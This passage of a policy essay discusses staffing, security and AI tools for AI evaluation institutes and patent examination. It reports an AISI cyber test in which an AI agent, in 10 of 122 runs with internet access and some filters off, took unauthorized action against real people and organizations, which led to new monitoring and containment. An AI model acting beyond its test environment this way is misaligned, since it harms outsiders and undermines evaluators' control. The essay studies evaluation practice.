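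Hiring enough permanent staff for the busiest weeks would leave many without reviews at other times, though they could use that time for research. An institute could instead arrange outside help in advance. US Executive Order 14409 asks developers to make certain models available for up to 30 days before giving them to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers independently assess the standards the government applies under this order. These centers already have government contracts, technical staff and secure facilities, and they don't depend on developers for money. They could plausibly also help test models in busy periods, though they would need to practice the institute's methods first.

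### When testing has to stop

In summer 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lost part of its capacity because of a security incident, not because of the number of testers it had. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run one challenge 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and turning off some safety filters. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

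The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August and paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most evaluation activity. By then it had tightened control over internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. Several of its teams worked on the changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

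The institute has not said how many people this took. If 30 people worked on it full time for eight weeks, they spent 9,600 hours, about as many as one and a half of the reviews in the calculation above. Stopping was right, because an institute that harms outsiders during its tests may lose both public trust and developers' cooperation. But a staffing plan should not assume that every test will run on schedule, and it should include security engineers who can fix such problems without taking testers away from their work.

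Some of the institute's work continued despite the pause. In late September it published results from simulated tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and by December it was reporting difficult cybersecurity tests again. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-defended simulated company network in which the testers had not planted an attack route.

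For about the last week of the pause, the White House's request that American developers withhold new models was also in effect. More testers would have solved neither problem. A partner institute with its own secure test systems could have taken over some of the paused work if developers had given it access.

### Can AI tools replace some of the hours?

Better tools could reduce the hours a review needs. In the example above, a tool that doubled k would shorten the best review from 5,500 to 3,100 hours and reduce the total of staff costs and expected harm by about $580,000 per model. The US patent office has tried to achieve similar gains in its prior art searches.

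The office gave examiners two AI search features in 2021 and 2022. One finds documents similar to a document the examiner selects, and the other finds patents similar to a passage of the application. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025) found that the office had spent about $71.5 million on the search tool by July 2024 but could not say whether it worked as intended. The office counted how many examiners used the tool but did not measure whether their searches improved, and one official said success had meant simply releasing it.

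The $71.5 million for the search tool would have paid for nearly two more hours on every application for a year. After examiners received two extra hours in 2010, they made better decisions on some drug patents, but nobody knows what the search tool achieved. The tool may still be the better purchase, because examiners can use it for many years.

Of the examiners who had used the features and answered the inspector general's survey, only 40 percent were satisfied with one and 36 percent with the other. About a fifth of examiners completed the survey, so the results may not represent the rest. *Bureaucratic Backchannel* (Bateyko, Gosciak and colleagues, 2025) reports similar dissatisfaction in 134 discussions on a Reddit forum for patent examiners. Some posters called the similarity searches unreliable and said they rarely used them. The researchers warn that some people on the forum may not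 be examiners, and that those who post may not be typical.

The office has also banned outside chatbots such as ChatGPT. Before the ban, some examiners on the forum had received misleading or invented prior art from language models, while others had found them useful for improving search queries. AI models have improved enormously since then, so these experiences are a poor guide to what the tools can do in late 2026. A current model might find documents that the older tools missed, and an examiner can check whether a reference is real by trying to open it.

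The lesson that remains useful is to measure the benefit. The office agreed with the inspector general's recommendations, which included setting measurable goals for its AI tools. But GAO found that the office had not evaluated the outcomes of 7 of its 14 pilot programs in a way that could inform a decision to expand them. A newer pilot gives applicants automated search results before examination. To measure the benefit, the office could choose at random which volunteers receive the results, then have reviewers check the final decisions without knowing which group each application belongs to.

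AI evaluation bodies have begun building their own tools. The AI Security Institute has released Transect, which helps testers follow what an AI agent did, decide what to investigate and check their interpretation against the record. Another tool, optstop, keeps running a test where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. Optstop applies the same principle as the formula for review time, but saves computing power instead of staff hours.

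The institute could measure how much such tools help by planting known flaws in test records and giving the records to two groups of testers, one with the tool and one without. Some of the flaws would need to be ones that the tool's AI model is likely to miss. Otherwise testers may come to rely on a tool that shares the blind spots of the model they are testing.

Applicants can use AI too, which could cancel out the reviewers' gains. Nobody appears to have measured how AI affects the length of patent applications, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose an examiner with 20 hours spends 4 reading the application and 16 searching. If applicants use AI to write three times as much, and her reading time triples, she has 8 hours left to search. Her search tool would have to double the rate at which she finds flaws to keep her results the same.

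AI developers could likewise produce a safety case of several thousand pages at little cost. A reviewer could use AI to summarize it, but a summary can leave out the one paragraph that undermines the argument. An institute could instead limit the length of the main safety case and require developers to link each claim to its evidence. Developers could still attach any amount of supporting material, and reviewers would know which parts the argument depends on.
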